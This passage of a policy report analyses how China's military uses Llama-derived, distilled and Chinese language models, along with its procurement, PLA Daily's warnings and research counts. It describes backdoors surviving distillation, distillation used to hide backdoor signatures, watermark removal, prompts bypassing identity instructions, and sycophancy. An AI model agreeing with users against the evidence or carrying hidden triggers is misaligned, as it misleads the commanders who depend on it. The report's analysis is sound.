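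Little public evidence shows how far military researchers have switched to Chinese frameworks. Haver's summaries of three PLA patent applications from late 2024 name many language models but neither Chinese framework. One application lists the ERNIE models, which Baidu builds with PaddlePaddle, but also GPT-4, Llama and Claude. Meta released Llama with PyTorch code, so the Chinese projects that started from Llama probably started in PyTorch.

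### ChatBIT and other models built on Llama

The best-known of these projects is ChatBIT, which Zhang, Li and colleagues built to answer questions about military intelligence from public sources (*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, 2024). Two of the six authors work at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, so this is PLA research. The others are at the Beijing Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, and Minzu University of China.

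The researchers said that existing language models hallucinated too much for direct use in intelligence work. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B into a model called ChatBIT. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU than Vicuna-13B, another model derived from LLaMA, and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but their scores measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. "The radar can track ten targets" and "the radar cannot track ten targets" overlap almost completely. Fine-tuning on military dialogues would also raise the scores by teaching the model the usual phrasing. Cheung cites one example in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. This is more direct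 evidence of accuracy, but it is a single case. None of these comparisons would reveal a backdoor.

ChatBIT's exact origin is slightly unclear. Pomfret and Pang (2024), who broke the story for Reuters, call the base model Llama 2 but say it was released in February 2023, when Meta announced the first Llama. The name in the researchers' abstract also fits the first version. Anyone checking ChatBIT for inherited faults would need to know exactly which file it came from.

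Meta told Reuters that the PLA's use of Llama was unauthorised, and Cheung points out that the licence forbids military use. But the licence doesn't stop a downloaded copy of Llama from running. ChatBIT can work without contact with Meta, so its users' questions need not leave the PLA's network. The remaining risk is in the weights and the 100,000 records from the internet.

Chinese researchers mostly faulted Llama for gaps in its knowledge. According to Cheung, they complained that its training data were too general for military work and included too little Chinese. Fine-tuning can reduce these problems, but not the risk of an undetected backdoor.

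Haver and Cheung describe other military-linked projects from the same year. Those marked "patent" are patent applications, and naming a model in an application doesn't prove that anyone used the model.

| Date | Institution | Models named | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | An institute of the arms maker NORINCO | Llama 2 | Behaviour of simulated troops |
| September 2024 (patent) | Academy of Military Science, Systems Engineering Institute | GPT-4, Llama, Claude and Chinese models | Summaries of public intelligence |
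| October 2024 | AVIC, the state aircraft maker | Llama 2 | Choosing how to jam enemy radar |
| October 2024 (patent) | NUDT | Llama 2 and Code Llama | Processing satellite images |
| October 2024 (patent) | NORINCO's ordnance research academy | ChatGLM, a Chinese model | Intelligence from public and secret sources |
| December 2024 (patent) | Academy of Military Science, information centre | Llama, BLOOM and Chinese models | Chinese news briefs from English websites |

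The 2023 list of generative AI risks came from researchers at the information centre in the last row. One of the centre's staff, Geng Guotong, worked on both ChatBIT and the December patent application.

The PLA and its suppliers may be choosing between foreign and Chinese models according to how secret a project is. ChatBIT and the news briefs use public information, while the project designed to learn from agents' reports and intercepted signals starts from a Chinese model. But the NUDT application doesn't fit this pattern, because in its example a user asks for reconnaissance targets. AVIC's project is also close to combat. In simulation, Llama 2 set the general parameters for jamming and a second program made quick adjustments, which raised the reward score by 25% to 31%.

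### The Reuters review and Unit 96941

Researchers can also use a foreign model without having its weights. In distillation, they train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Reuters' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), published at the end of July, drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, and Reuters added about two dozen cases.

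Distillation is also a routine way to shrink one's own model, so the 80 documents can't all be counted as copying from American models. In 2024, NUDT researchers used it to fit an image-processing model on drones, so that the drones could keep analysing video after losing contact. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science did much the same with a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. Reuters doesn't report that either team distilled from an American model.

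Researchers at North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that classifies social media posts. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China. A team from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police used OpenAI's InstructGPT to teach a smaller model to reason step by step. They collected eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

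According to Reuters, researchers at PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing judged third-party models unsuitable for classified information but used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code. They then used GPT-3.5's summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters calls 96941 an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which uses unit numbers beginning with 96.

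The abstract of *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports only part of this account. It objects to sending code to an "untrusted third party" but doesn't mention military or classified code. It follows, almost sentence by sentence, the abstract of an American paper, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (2023), by Su and McMillan at the University of Notre Dame, who used public Java programs. Both abstracts describe a student model with 350 million weights that performs about as well as GPT-3.5.

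If You and colleagues used the same public programs, they gave OpenAI no military secrets. That seems more likely than Reuters' version, because sending sensitive code to GPT-3.5 would have caused the leak the method is supposed to prevent. The "domestic" model may also have been foreign. The abstract calls it only "open source", and Su and McMillan's student model of that size was jam, an open American model. The abstract alone doesn't settle either point, but it clearly shows that the unit distrusted outside services and relied on GPT-3.5's output.

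### What distillation removes and what it carries over

Once training is finished, the student model runs without the foreign model, so OpenAI can't switch the student off, change it or read the questions that officers put to it. The questions researchers send to the teacher model during training can still reveal what they are working on, unless they use harmless examples.

The student learns by copying. If the teacher gives probabilities t₁, t₂ and so on for the possible answers, and the student gives s₁, s₂ and so on, training reduces

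−(t₁ log s₁ + t₂ log s₂ + …).

A student model is trained to match the teacher model's probabilities, so a teacher that gives a muddy launcher a 60% chance of being a truck will pass on that mistake. Commercial services often return only text, in which case the student learns to reproduce the text, including its mistakes.

Su and McMillan collected GPT-3.5's one-sentence summaries of 2.15 million pieces of Java code to train a student model. In a survey, programmers judged about 90% of a small sample accurate, compared with 74% of summaries written by the people who wrote the code. If that rate held for the whole collection, the student model learned from roughly 215,000 summaries that a programmer would not have called accurate.

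The student model can add its own mistakes. One piece of code in the study reports an error if the requested end time is earlier than the current time. A student model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries wrote that it reports an error if the requested time "is not found". A programmer who relied on this fluent but incorrect summary could misunderstand when the program will stop.

Distilled models also work well on a narrower range of inputs than the models they imitate. Su and McMillan cite earlier research that found small imitations of ChatGPT have trouble with requests unlike their training examples. A distilled model trained on public Java code might do badly on the C code in a missile and still produce a summary that sounds confident.

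Biases are harder to filter out than random errors. Researchers at Guizhou Minzu University, a civilian institution, kept only GPT-3.5 answers that agreed with each other. This removes random errors, but a bias that appears in every answer passes the check. In June 2024, researchers at China's main police university warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. They were not writing for the PLA, and RAND found no PLA articles devoted to making AI "politically reliable". RAND suggests that the PLA may take this for granted. Haver also sees a danger in models that follow party ideology, because they could make intelligence analysis less objective.

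Safeguards may disappear, as Anthropic warned in response to the Reuters findings. A student model trained only on a teacher model's code summaries has no examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests, so it can't learn to refuse from them. The PLA would probably not mind losing refusals to discuss weapons, but the teacher's tendency to admit uncertainty could disappear for the same reason, and that loss might be a problem for the PLA.

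Backdoors may pass from teacher to student less easily than ordinary errors. If a trigger is rare, the teacher's training examples probably never contain the hidden behaviour, so the student can't learn it from them. But a supplier that recognised a military customer could deliberately alter the teacher's answers. Distillation can also help an attacker. Cheung describes a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China that uses it to weaken the unusual features that help defenders recognise a backdoored model.

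Developers put watermarks in models to prove ownership. Some watermarks work like backdoors, because the model gives a preset answer to a secret input. Researchers from the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Information Engineering University have studied how to remove watermarks while keeping the model's abilities. Cheung sees this as a way to hide where a model came from. The same techniques might also help the PLA remove backdoors from foreign models, though only the kinds the techniques were designed to find.

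PLA researchers now worry about distillation of their own models. In January 2026 a team at the Army Engineering University described "data-free distillation", in which an attacker reconstructs a model's abilities without access to its weights. The team proposed masking the information that the model's public outputs reveal.

### Chinese open models

Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen have removed much of the need to build on Llama. The PLA can download the open versions and run them on its own network, and Haver judges that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. Meta's licence no longer matters when the PLA uses these models, and Beijing can inspect and punish the companies that develop them.

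The models may still have learned from American ones. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts designed to bypass the models' instructions about their identity. In Cheung's account, Qwen-Max then called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest deliberate distillation but don't prove it, because the web is full of chatbot transcripts that a model could pick up in ordinary training. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Beijing rejects accusations of illicit copying, and the developer Moonshot AI denies building its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

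The uncertainty is a problem for the PLA whether or not anyone broke the rules. A unit that fine-tunes DeepSeek may inherit mistakes that began in an OpenAI model, and it has no record of which training examples they came from. A unit using Llama at least knew which company had trained the model.

Chinese models also still depend on foreign technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* argues that the approach behind DeepSeek's success depends partly on Western open-source software. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips. A flaw in those chips would affect the finished weights only if it had changed the training, so running the model on Ascend chips would remove part of the risk. The software framework and its many packages would still need checking.

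Open weights create a further problem, even when the model is Chinese. If the PLA fine-tunes a public version of Qwen, an enemy can download the same version and search it for weaknesses with full access to the weights. In the radar experiments, attacks worked far better with that access than without it. Fine-tuning would change the model, but a small LoRA correction might leave many of the weaknesses in place. The PLA could avoid this by training a large model from scratch and keeping it secret, but that would take far more data and computing power, and American export controls make the best chips hard to get.

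## What the PLA buys and what it warns its commanders about

The PLA keeps ordering AI despite these risks, and its newspaper keeps warning officers not to rely on it too much. Both the orders and the warnings are rough measures of how far the PLA trusts the AI it fields. An order alone is weak evidence of trust, because a system passes through several stages before it affects a battle. The PLA asks for it, may buy it, tries it out, and may then issue it to ordinary units. A request shows that somebody in the PLA wants the system, and a purchase shows that a supplier made an acceptable offer. Neither requires much trust, but fielding the system does, especially if units then have fewer people checking its output.

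### Requests from 2023 and 2024

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (notices inviting firms to offer a product) that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The three CSET researchers found the requests with keywords and a language model, then read a large subset by hand to pick out those on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The collection contains no classified requests, and the researchers found none for a major weapon system. The notices have since disappeared from the internet and the study doesn't cite them individually, so outsiders can't check the quotations.

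The PLA wanted software for decisions at every level. For strategy, it asked for programs that would gather news, social media posts and business data to predict how events would develop. One operational request described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues also found many requests for software to find and recognise targets, especially ships and submarines.

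Some PLA requests address weaknesses that Chinese researchers had described. NUDT's audit found that radar recognisers relied on the ground around a vehicle to identify it. The PLA asked for ways to remove background clutter from sensor data and to help missiles tell targets from clutter. It also asked for software that could detect camouflaged soldiers.

Most of the requests came with small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experimentation, with low expectations for each project. That seems right, since a buyer with ten cheap prototypes can afford to see eight of them fail. But the schedule leaves little time for testing. Even if a supplier delivered on the first day and the PLA then ran one live trial a day for six months, about 180 trials without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to

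3/180 ≈ 1.7%.

That is enough to decide whether to keep funding a prototype, but not to approve a weapon. The PLA may test the better prototypes for longer after delivery.

### Clauses on accuracy and deception

The most exact requirements in the study are for guarding military bases. Some requests for face recognition specified an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million and up to 97% accuracy on faces turned 60 degrees to the side. Others required "anti-spoofing" features, meant to stop an intruder from fooling the system with a photograph, or a "liveness" check that a real person is at the camera.

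Even a limit of one in 10 million may be looser than it sounds. Suppose it means the chance of wrongly matching two different people. Another request wanted storage for five million faces, and a search through that many would produce on average

5,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.5

false matches. About four searches in ten would then flag at least one wrong person.

The PLA also asked for software to detect deepfakes, meaning faked images and video of people. One request specified four detection models and three benchmark data sets. If one model misses a forgery, the others might still detect it, and the buyer could use the benchmarks to measure how often all four fail.

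Probasco and colleagues mention no clause that requires a decision aid to explain its recommendations, sets a minimum accuracy for a target recogniser, or requires testing against adversarial examples. This is only weak evidence that the PLA doesn't ask for such things, because the researchers quoted requests to illustrate what the PLA wanted and didn't count clauses by type.

Face recognition is also much easier to specify. Showing an error rate below one in 10 million takes about 30 million comparisons without a mistake. Photographs of 8,000 people give almost 32 million pairs (though the pairs aren't independent), but nobody has a comparable collection of photographs of enemy missile launchers.

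### DeepSeek and Qwen in the House report

More recent PLA requests name particular language models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced on 20 November that it had finished a joint investigation with the House Committee on Homeland Security, mainly into American companies that use Chinese models. In the foreword to the full report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the two Republican chairmen compare these models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid to have removed from American networks. The chairmen had a reason to pick striking PLA requests, because the requests support their case for restrictions.

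IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a story from an Indian news agency, describes five of these notices.

| Date | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models on a military office network, adaptable for local use |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system", to support development work with the models |
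| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Help with writing software and AI agents, on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions, on local machines |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range that supports "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

All five are from the request stage, and in May the PLA was only asking for comments on a planned project. In January it was looking for servers on which to develop something, so that notice doesn't show that DeepSeek helps to command troops. A cyber range is a place where people train on computer systems, though what they learn there would also work on real targets. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

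The only safeguard IANS mentions is running the models on local machines or closed networks, which does not stop them from inventing facts. The House Homeland Security Committee warns American buyers that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. PLA buyers of the same models also have that problem, although they probably worry less about sabotage by a Chinese developer.

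The committees also reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the bureau and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed, so the visits are not evidence of a purchase.

### Systems bought, tried and in use

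Evidence of purchases comes from award notices, which name the winner of a contract. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) points to a companion study by McFaul and colleagues of 2,857 such notices from the same two years. The two collections are separate and nobody has matched the awards to the 9,000 requests, so dividing 2,857 by 9,000 would not give the share of requests that led to a contract.

The best account of DeepSeek purchases is Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025). They found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and report that private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose military contracts are all for AI hardware. Its computers run mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated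 the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen, but couldn't verify all the tenders the Jamestown Foundation had found.

Cheung and Lau report that some trials had already begun. PLA institutes disagreed about what results to expect. NUDT researchers praised DeepSeek for needing less energy and computing power than its rivals. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered the R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. The V3 model suited these platforms better but reasoned less deeply, and it sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions are the same size, so the experts may have had smaller, distilled versions in mind. Defence institutes also complained that evaluations used samples too small to support firm conclusions.

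Doubts like these may be changing what the PLA buys. Haver judges that the PLA has probably noticed the limits of general-purpose models in intelligence work and now prefers specialised ones.

The PLA has given AI more authority in simulations. In 2024 Chen reported that an AI commander had supreme authority in large computer war games involving all branches of the PLA. Its developers confined it to a laboratory at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. The experiment shows that the PLA is interested in AI command, but it required little trust in the AI because losing a war game does no harm.

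There is little public evidence of fielded systems, and the clearest cases are in training. In September 2026 PLA Daily described an air force simulator centre where a fighter pilot finishes a virtual dogfight and immediately receives flight data and an assessment of the tactics, which an instructor can correct if it is wrong. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the military has also said several kinds of weapon platform, including unmanned ones, already use AI. Such statements show that the PLA trusts AI with some task on those platforms, but not which task or how often a person checks the result.

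### Warnings in PLA Daily

Most *PLA Daily* readers are serving soldiers and armed police, and editors check its articles against military and party positions, according to the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a 2025 essay in the newspaper. Its warnings therefore reach many of the people who will use the new systems. The newspaper also promotes those systems. Liu reported that in April 2026 it called AI adoption inevitable and told the PLA to speed it up. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found the same mixture in more than 370 of its articles, which predict large advantages from AI but also acknowledge the risks of malfunction, biased data and enemy manipulation.

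The warning of 9 June 2026 concerned sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user even when the user is wrong. The paper called it a "severe threat" as the military brings generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and war games. It blamed how developers train models and the human feedback they collect. In a common form of this training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If people like agreement even slightly more than correction, the model learns to agree.

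In Liu's summary, *PLA Daily* feared that such a model would confirm a choice the commander had already made and ignore the alternatives. A small example shows what the commander loses. Suppose the enemy can attack in one of two places and the commander guesses correctly 60% of the time. An independent adviser who is right 70% of the time makes agreement valuable, because when the two agree they are right in

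0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 78% of cases.

Now replace the adviser with a model that agrees 95% of the time when the commander is right and 90% of the time when the commander is wrong. When the two agree, they are right in

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 61% of cases.

The commander has gained one percentage point of accuracy and probably a good deal of confidence.

Sycophancy is easier to test for than most of the faults that worry the PLA. A tester can ask a model each question twice, saying once that the commander favours the north and once that the commander favours the south, and count how often the recommendation changes. The test needs no combat data, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer.

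Researchers outside China share this worry. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) presents Jonathan Kwik's study of the same danger, published ten months before the *PLA Daily* article. Kwik recommends designing these assistants better and training their users better.

In April 2025, *PLA Daily* had also warned against dependence on technology and urged drills in overruling bad advice. Such drills would be useful only if they also penalized officers for rejecting good advice. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are bad, and officers catch 6 of those but also reject 9 of the 90 good ones. Counting the 4 bad recommendations they accepted, they would make 13 mistakes, compared with 10 if they had followed every recommendation.

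PLA Daily has continued to publish similar arguments. On 1 October 2026 it wrote that a technical advantage does not automatically become fighting ability, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone. On 5 November it argued that uncertainty in command remains despite AI, but has moved into every link of the command chain, where it is harder to see. On 3 December it acknowledged algorithms' speed, pattern recognition and capacity for information, but said that value judgements and final responsibility belong to people.

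### Lim's count of the articles

Lim measured how often *PLA Daily* articles explicitly give a human commander the final authority over AI-supported operations. The collection, which Lim also used in the work on data fabrication, holds more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026, about 57,000 of which deal with AI, command or party control. Articles that mention AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. Those that explicitly give a commander the final authority rose from 45 to 153, or from about 4.7% to 6.1% of the AI articles.

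If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 such articles in 2025 instead of 153, so the change in emphasis accounts for only 36 of them, and even that may be an overestimate. Over the same years, articles that link AI to command roughly tripled, while assertions of the commander's authority rose 3.4-fold. Most of the increase therefore comes from the paper writing more about AI in command, though the reassurances grew slightly faster than that coverage.

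Lim's counts come from a program that searched the full text of each article for Chinese terms and for combinations of phrases close together, such as "the commander decides" or "humans bear final responsibility". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, so Lim treats the counts as a measure of how often the paper frames the issue this way rather than as a close reading of each article. A keyword search can't easily separate an article's main argument from a stock phrase in its last paragraph, and it might also pick up some descriptions of American doctrine.

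*PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission and prints nothing without authorisation. Lim therefore takes the counts as evidence of "institutional commitment", a position that the PLA has repeatedly approved, and makes no claim about what officers privately believe. The position leaves room for a lot of automation. The paper also discusses arrangements in which a machine acts within set limits and the commander keeps the right to intervene, though the final authority of an officer with two seconds to stop a drone swarm would be mostly nominal.

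### Xi's distrust of his officers

Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want decision aids partly because it doubts its officers' ability to make decisions. In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, the same three researchers wrote that China's leaders don't fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for weak and inexperienced officers. Lim questions this theory, having found almost no support for it in *PLA Daily*, which has insisted since the early years of the AI boom that machines assist commanders and cannot replace them.

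Lim concludes that if AI is replacing commanders' judgement, Xi is imposing this on an army that officially opposes it. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's distrust of his officers' competence, and thinks Xi hopes that machines will make up for the many officers he removes.

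The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and the requests in the CSET study date from 2023 and 2024, so the PLA can't have issued them to make up for the loss of Zhang and Liu, though earlier purges could have played a part. The United States, Israel and Ukraine also use AI to support command decisions, and purges aren't needed to explain why. The newspaper's silence is also weak evidence, since a paper run by Xi's own commission could hardly print that he thinks his officers are incompetent.

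A decision aid might help an honest officer who plans badly, but it would do little about a capable one whom Xi suspects of disloyalty, except perhaps by recording that officer's decisions. The official grounds for the investigations were serious violations of discipline and law, not poor generalship.

Lim's argument is stronger on how the purges affect the software's users. *PLA Daily* says commanders should be able to tell when a machine is wrong, and that takes experience. By one estimate that Lim cites, barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders, and nearly half have acting ones. An acting commander who wrongly overrules the software has an obvious mistake to answer for, so following its advice may feel safer, whatever the newspaper says about final responsibility.

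## Counting the research

Lim counted newspaper articles to measure what the PLA tells its officers about AI. A count of scientific papers can show how many people work on deceiving or protecting AI, where they work, and whether their output is growing. Two organisations publish such counts, and both put China first. Their figures don't separate military-linked papers from civilian ones, which is difficult to do.

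### China's share

The larger count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project of CSET. The Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning* and *AI safety* both cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The Observatory defines AI safety broadly, to include robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and value alignment (making a system pursue what its designers intended). Percentages in brackets are shares of the world total.

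| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial machine learning, articles | 8,984 (27%) | 6,064 (18%) |
| Change from 2019 to 2024 | +105% | −9% |
| Share of the most-cited tenth | 32% | 26% |
| AI safety, articles | 6,772 (12%) | 11,829 (21%) |
| Change from 2019 to 2024 | +365% | +66% |
| Share of the most-cited tenth | 16% | 30% |

Chinese institutions produced about four articles on adversarial machine learning for every three on AI safety, while American institutions produced about one for every two. The Observatory identifies the two subjects by different methods, so the ratios mean little by themselves. But it applies the same methods to both countries, so the contrast probably shows that Chinese researchers focus more than American ones on attacks on AI and defences against them. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that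 safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones.

Nine of the ten institutions with the most articles on adversarial machine learning are Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads with 545, followed by Tsinghua University with 384. None of the ten is a PLA body, though Xidian University, in seventh place, has close defence ties. ASPI reports that SASTIND and the radar conglomerate CETC help supervise it.

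There appears to be no public count of papers on this subject by NUDT or the Academy of Military Science. The tenth institution on the Observatory's list has 204 articles, so NUDT and the Academy presumably each have fewer, unless the database has split their papers among several names. NUDT is more prominent in the neighbouring field of electronic warfare, where ASPI's 2024 report ranks it first in the world for research. China accounts for 51.5% of the most-cited papers in that field.

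ASPI's tracker counts only the most-cited tenth of papers each year. ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025) defines its "adversarial AI" category to include attacks such as data poisoning and defences such as robust training. The 2024 report gives China 31.1% of these papers for 2019 to 2023, against 19.5% for the runner-up. Seven of the top ten institutions were Chinese. China overtook the United States in yearly output around 2019.

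In the same report, China's share of all machine learning research was 36.5%, slightly higher than its share of adversarial AI research, so these figures don't show that China has a special interest in attacking AI. Chinese science has grown in nearly every subject. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts China's share of research across 74 technologies at nearly 40%, up from 13% in 2005.

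The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, the latest update, from March 2026, reports that China's share has risen in all 74 technologies and that it now leads in 69. The update gives no figure for adversarial AI, which isn't one of the three technologies that are free to view, according to ASPI's *Research*, a page of answers for users. According to the update, China has a near-monopoly in four AI technologies, defined as at least three times the runner-up's output and eight of the top ten institutions. Adversarial AI doesn't seem to be among the four.

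### How definitions change the totals

ASPI found 8,409 papers on adversarial AI worldwide from 2003 to 2023. The Observatory found more than that from China alone from 2019 to 2024, and its percentages imply a world total of about 33,000.

Part of the gap comes from the databases and part from how each organisation decides which papers to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory's software compares an article's text with Wikipedia's descriptions of many subjects. The *Documentation* for the Observatory's almanac says that the software generally counts an article towards the three subjects that match best, which tends to raise the totals. Such a count could easily include papers on generative adversarial networks, which make images by training two networks against each other, even if the papers have nothing to do with deceiving a classifier.

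ASPI's figures also changed suspiciously between editions. Its *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) covered 2018 to 2022 and put China's share at 30.9% and the runner-up's at 25.1%. The United States, Britain and Australia together had 33.7%. A year later China's share was almost the same, but the runner-up's had fallen by 5.6 points.

The two periods have four years in common, so a real fall would have to come from replacing 2018 with 2023. If every year counted equally, the runner-up's share in 2023 would have been

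5 × 5.6 = 28 points

lower than in 2018. The number of papers grew, so the years don't count equally, but a collapse on anything like that scale is hard to believe. ASPI had revised its search terms in between, and that probably explains most of the change.

The ranking of institutions depends on similar choices. The University of California system was first in the 2023 edition. ASPI then split it into individual universities, and the next report ranked Tsinghua first for 2003 to 2023. The numbers are also small. The most-cited tenth contained only 977 papers over those 21 years, so China's 31.1% share for the last five years can't be more than about 300 papers.

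### Building a count of military-linked papers

A researcher counting only military-linked work would first have to choose the databases. ASPI uses Web of Science, a commercial index, and deliberately leaves out China's own citation database. Of the highly cited papers ASPI studied, 99.97% are in English. The Observatory merges five sources into a collection of more than 280 million articles. But Chinese policies have made Chinese-language data hard to obtain, so its almanac includes only articles with an English title or abstract. CSET's Map of Science, which groups related papers into clusters, also omits papers available only in China-based journals, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the map. A count of PLA research therefore also needs CNKI, the Chinese database where Bresnick found the journal articles on trust.

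The next step is to list the institutions, whose names vary between papers. NUDT appears in Chinese as 国防科技大学, or 国防科学技术大学 in older papers, and its English name uses either "Defense" or "Defence". The Academy of Military Science (军事科学院) is sometimes written "Academy of Military Sciences" in English, and its institutes may publish under their own names. Other PLA authors give only a unit number, and the Information Engineering University has used a cover name. ASPI's list of corrections to institution names has grown from about 400 to more than 2,000.

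The researcher must also decide which institutions are "military-linked". In August 2025 ASPI expanded its tracker of defence universities to include the Chinese Academy of Sciences and ten of the academy's institutes, according to the University of Marburg's *Major Expansion of ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025). A count based on the tracker would have excluded the academy's 545 articles in July and included the same articles in September.

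Searches in both English and Chinese can return unrelated papers. "Robustness" is also a standard term in control engineering. The Chinese word 对抗 ("adversarial") can mean any kind of confrontation, and 电子对抗 is electronic warfare. The full phrase 对抗样本 ("adversarial example") is much more specific, but searching for it would miss a paper about fooling detectors with paint if the paper never used the phrase. ASPI keeps its search terms secret so that nobody can manipulate the rankings, but this also means outsiders can't check the terms.

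The same work may appear on a preprint server, at a conference and in a journal, so researchers have to remove duplicates before counting. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of its database gives a workable rule. Two records count as one article if they match on any two of title, abstract, reference list and digital identifier. A match on one of these is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. Records from the same year with nearly identical text also count as one article. A Chinese article and its English translation could still be counted twice, because their titles and abstracts differ and the authors' names may be in different scripts.

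Removing duplicates also matters when adding up paper counts across subjects. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) reports that ASPI's collection fell from more than 9 million papers to 7.7 million when it counted each paper only once across all its technologies.

Finally, people have to read the papers and sort them into attack, defence, testing and explanation. Two readers at the Observatory and CSET agreed on 75% of 256 articles in a simpler task, judging whether each was relevant to AI safety. Choosing among four categories would probably be harder, because many papers belong in several. The 2021 review by Sun and colleagues covers attacks, defences and more than 20 measures of robustness. NUDT's first reflector paper describes an attack, presents it as a way to make recognisers more robust, and tests adversarial training. Two readers should therefore label each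 paper independently, using more than one label where needed and giving more weight to its experiments than to its stated purpose.

### What a filter does to the answer

Reading every paper takes too long for a large collection, so a researcher would probably use a program to pick out the military-linked ones first. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers really are military-linked. The program finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It reports

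80 + 0.05 × 900 = 125 papers,

of which 45, or 36%, are false. The total is 25% too high even though the program missed a fifth of the papers it was looking for.

Reading the 125 papers and removing the 45 mistakes would leave a count of 80, which is too low. Finding the missing 20 would mean searching the 875 papers the program rejected. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about two military-linked papers on average, with roughly a 10% chance of containing none.

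The same program does much worse when military-linked papers are rarer. If the collection had only 20, the program would find 16 of them and wrongly flag 49 other papers, so about three-quarters of the papers on its list would not be military-linked.

Misclassification can also create a false trend. Suppose the number of civilian papers doubles to 1,800 while the number of military-linked papers stays at 100. The program now counts 80 military-linked papers correctly and 90 civilian papers by mistake. Its total rises from 125 to 170, and the researcher reports that military-linked research has grown by 36%. This could realistically happen, since China's output on adversarial machine learning did double between 2019 and 2024.

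Real filters make errors of about this size. In tests, the Observatory's program for AI safety found 79.8% of the relevant articles, and 73.1% of those it flagged were relevant. If it performs equally well on Chinese articles, China's true total is nearer to

6,772 × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 6,200.

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total, but more than a quarter of the articles counted would still be on other topics.

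### Why affiliation misleads

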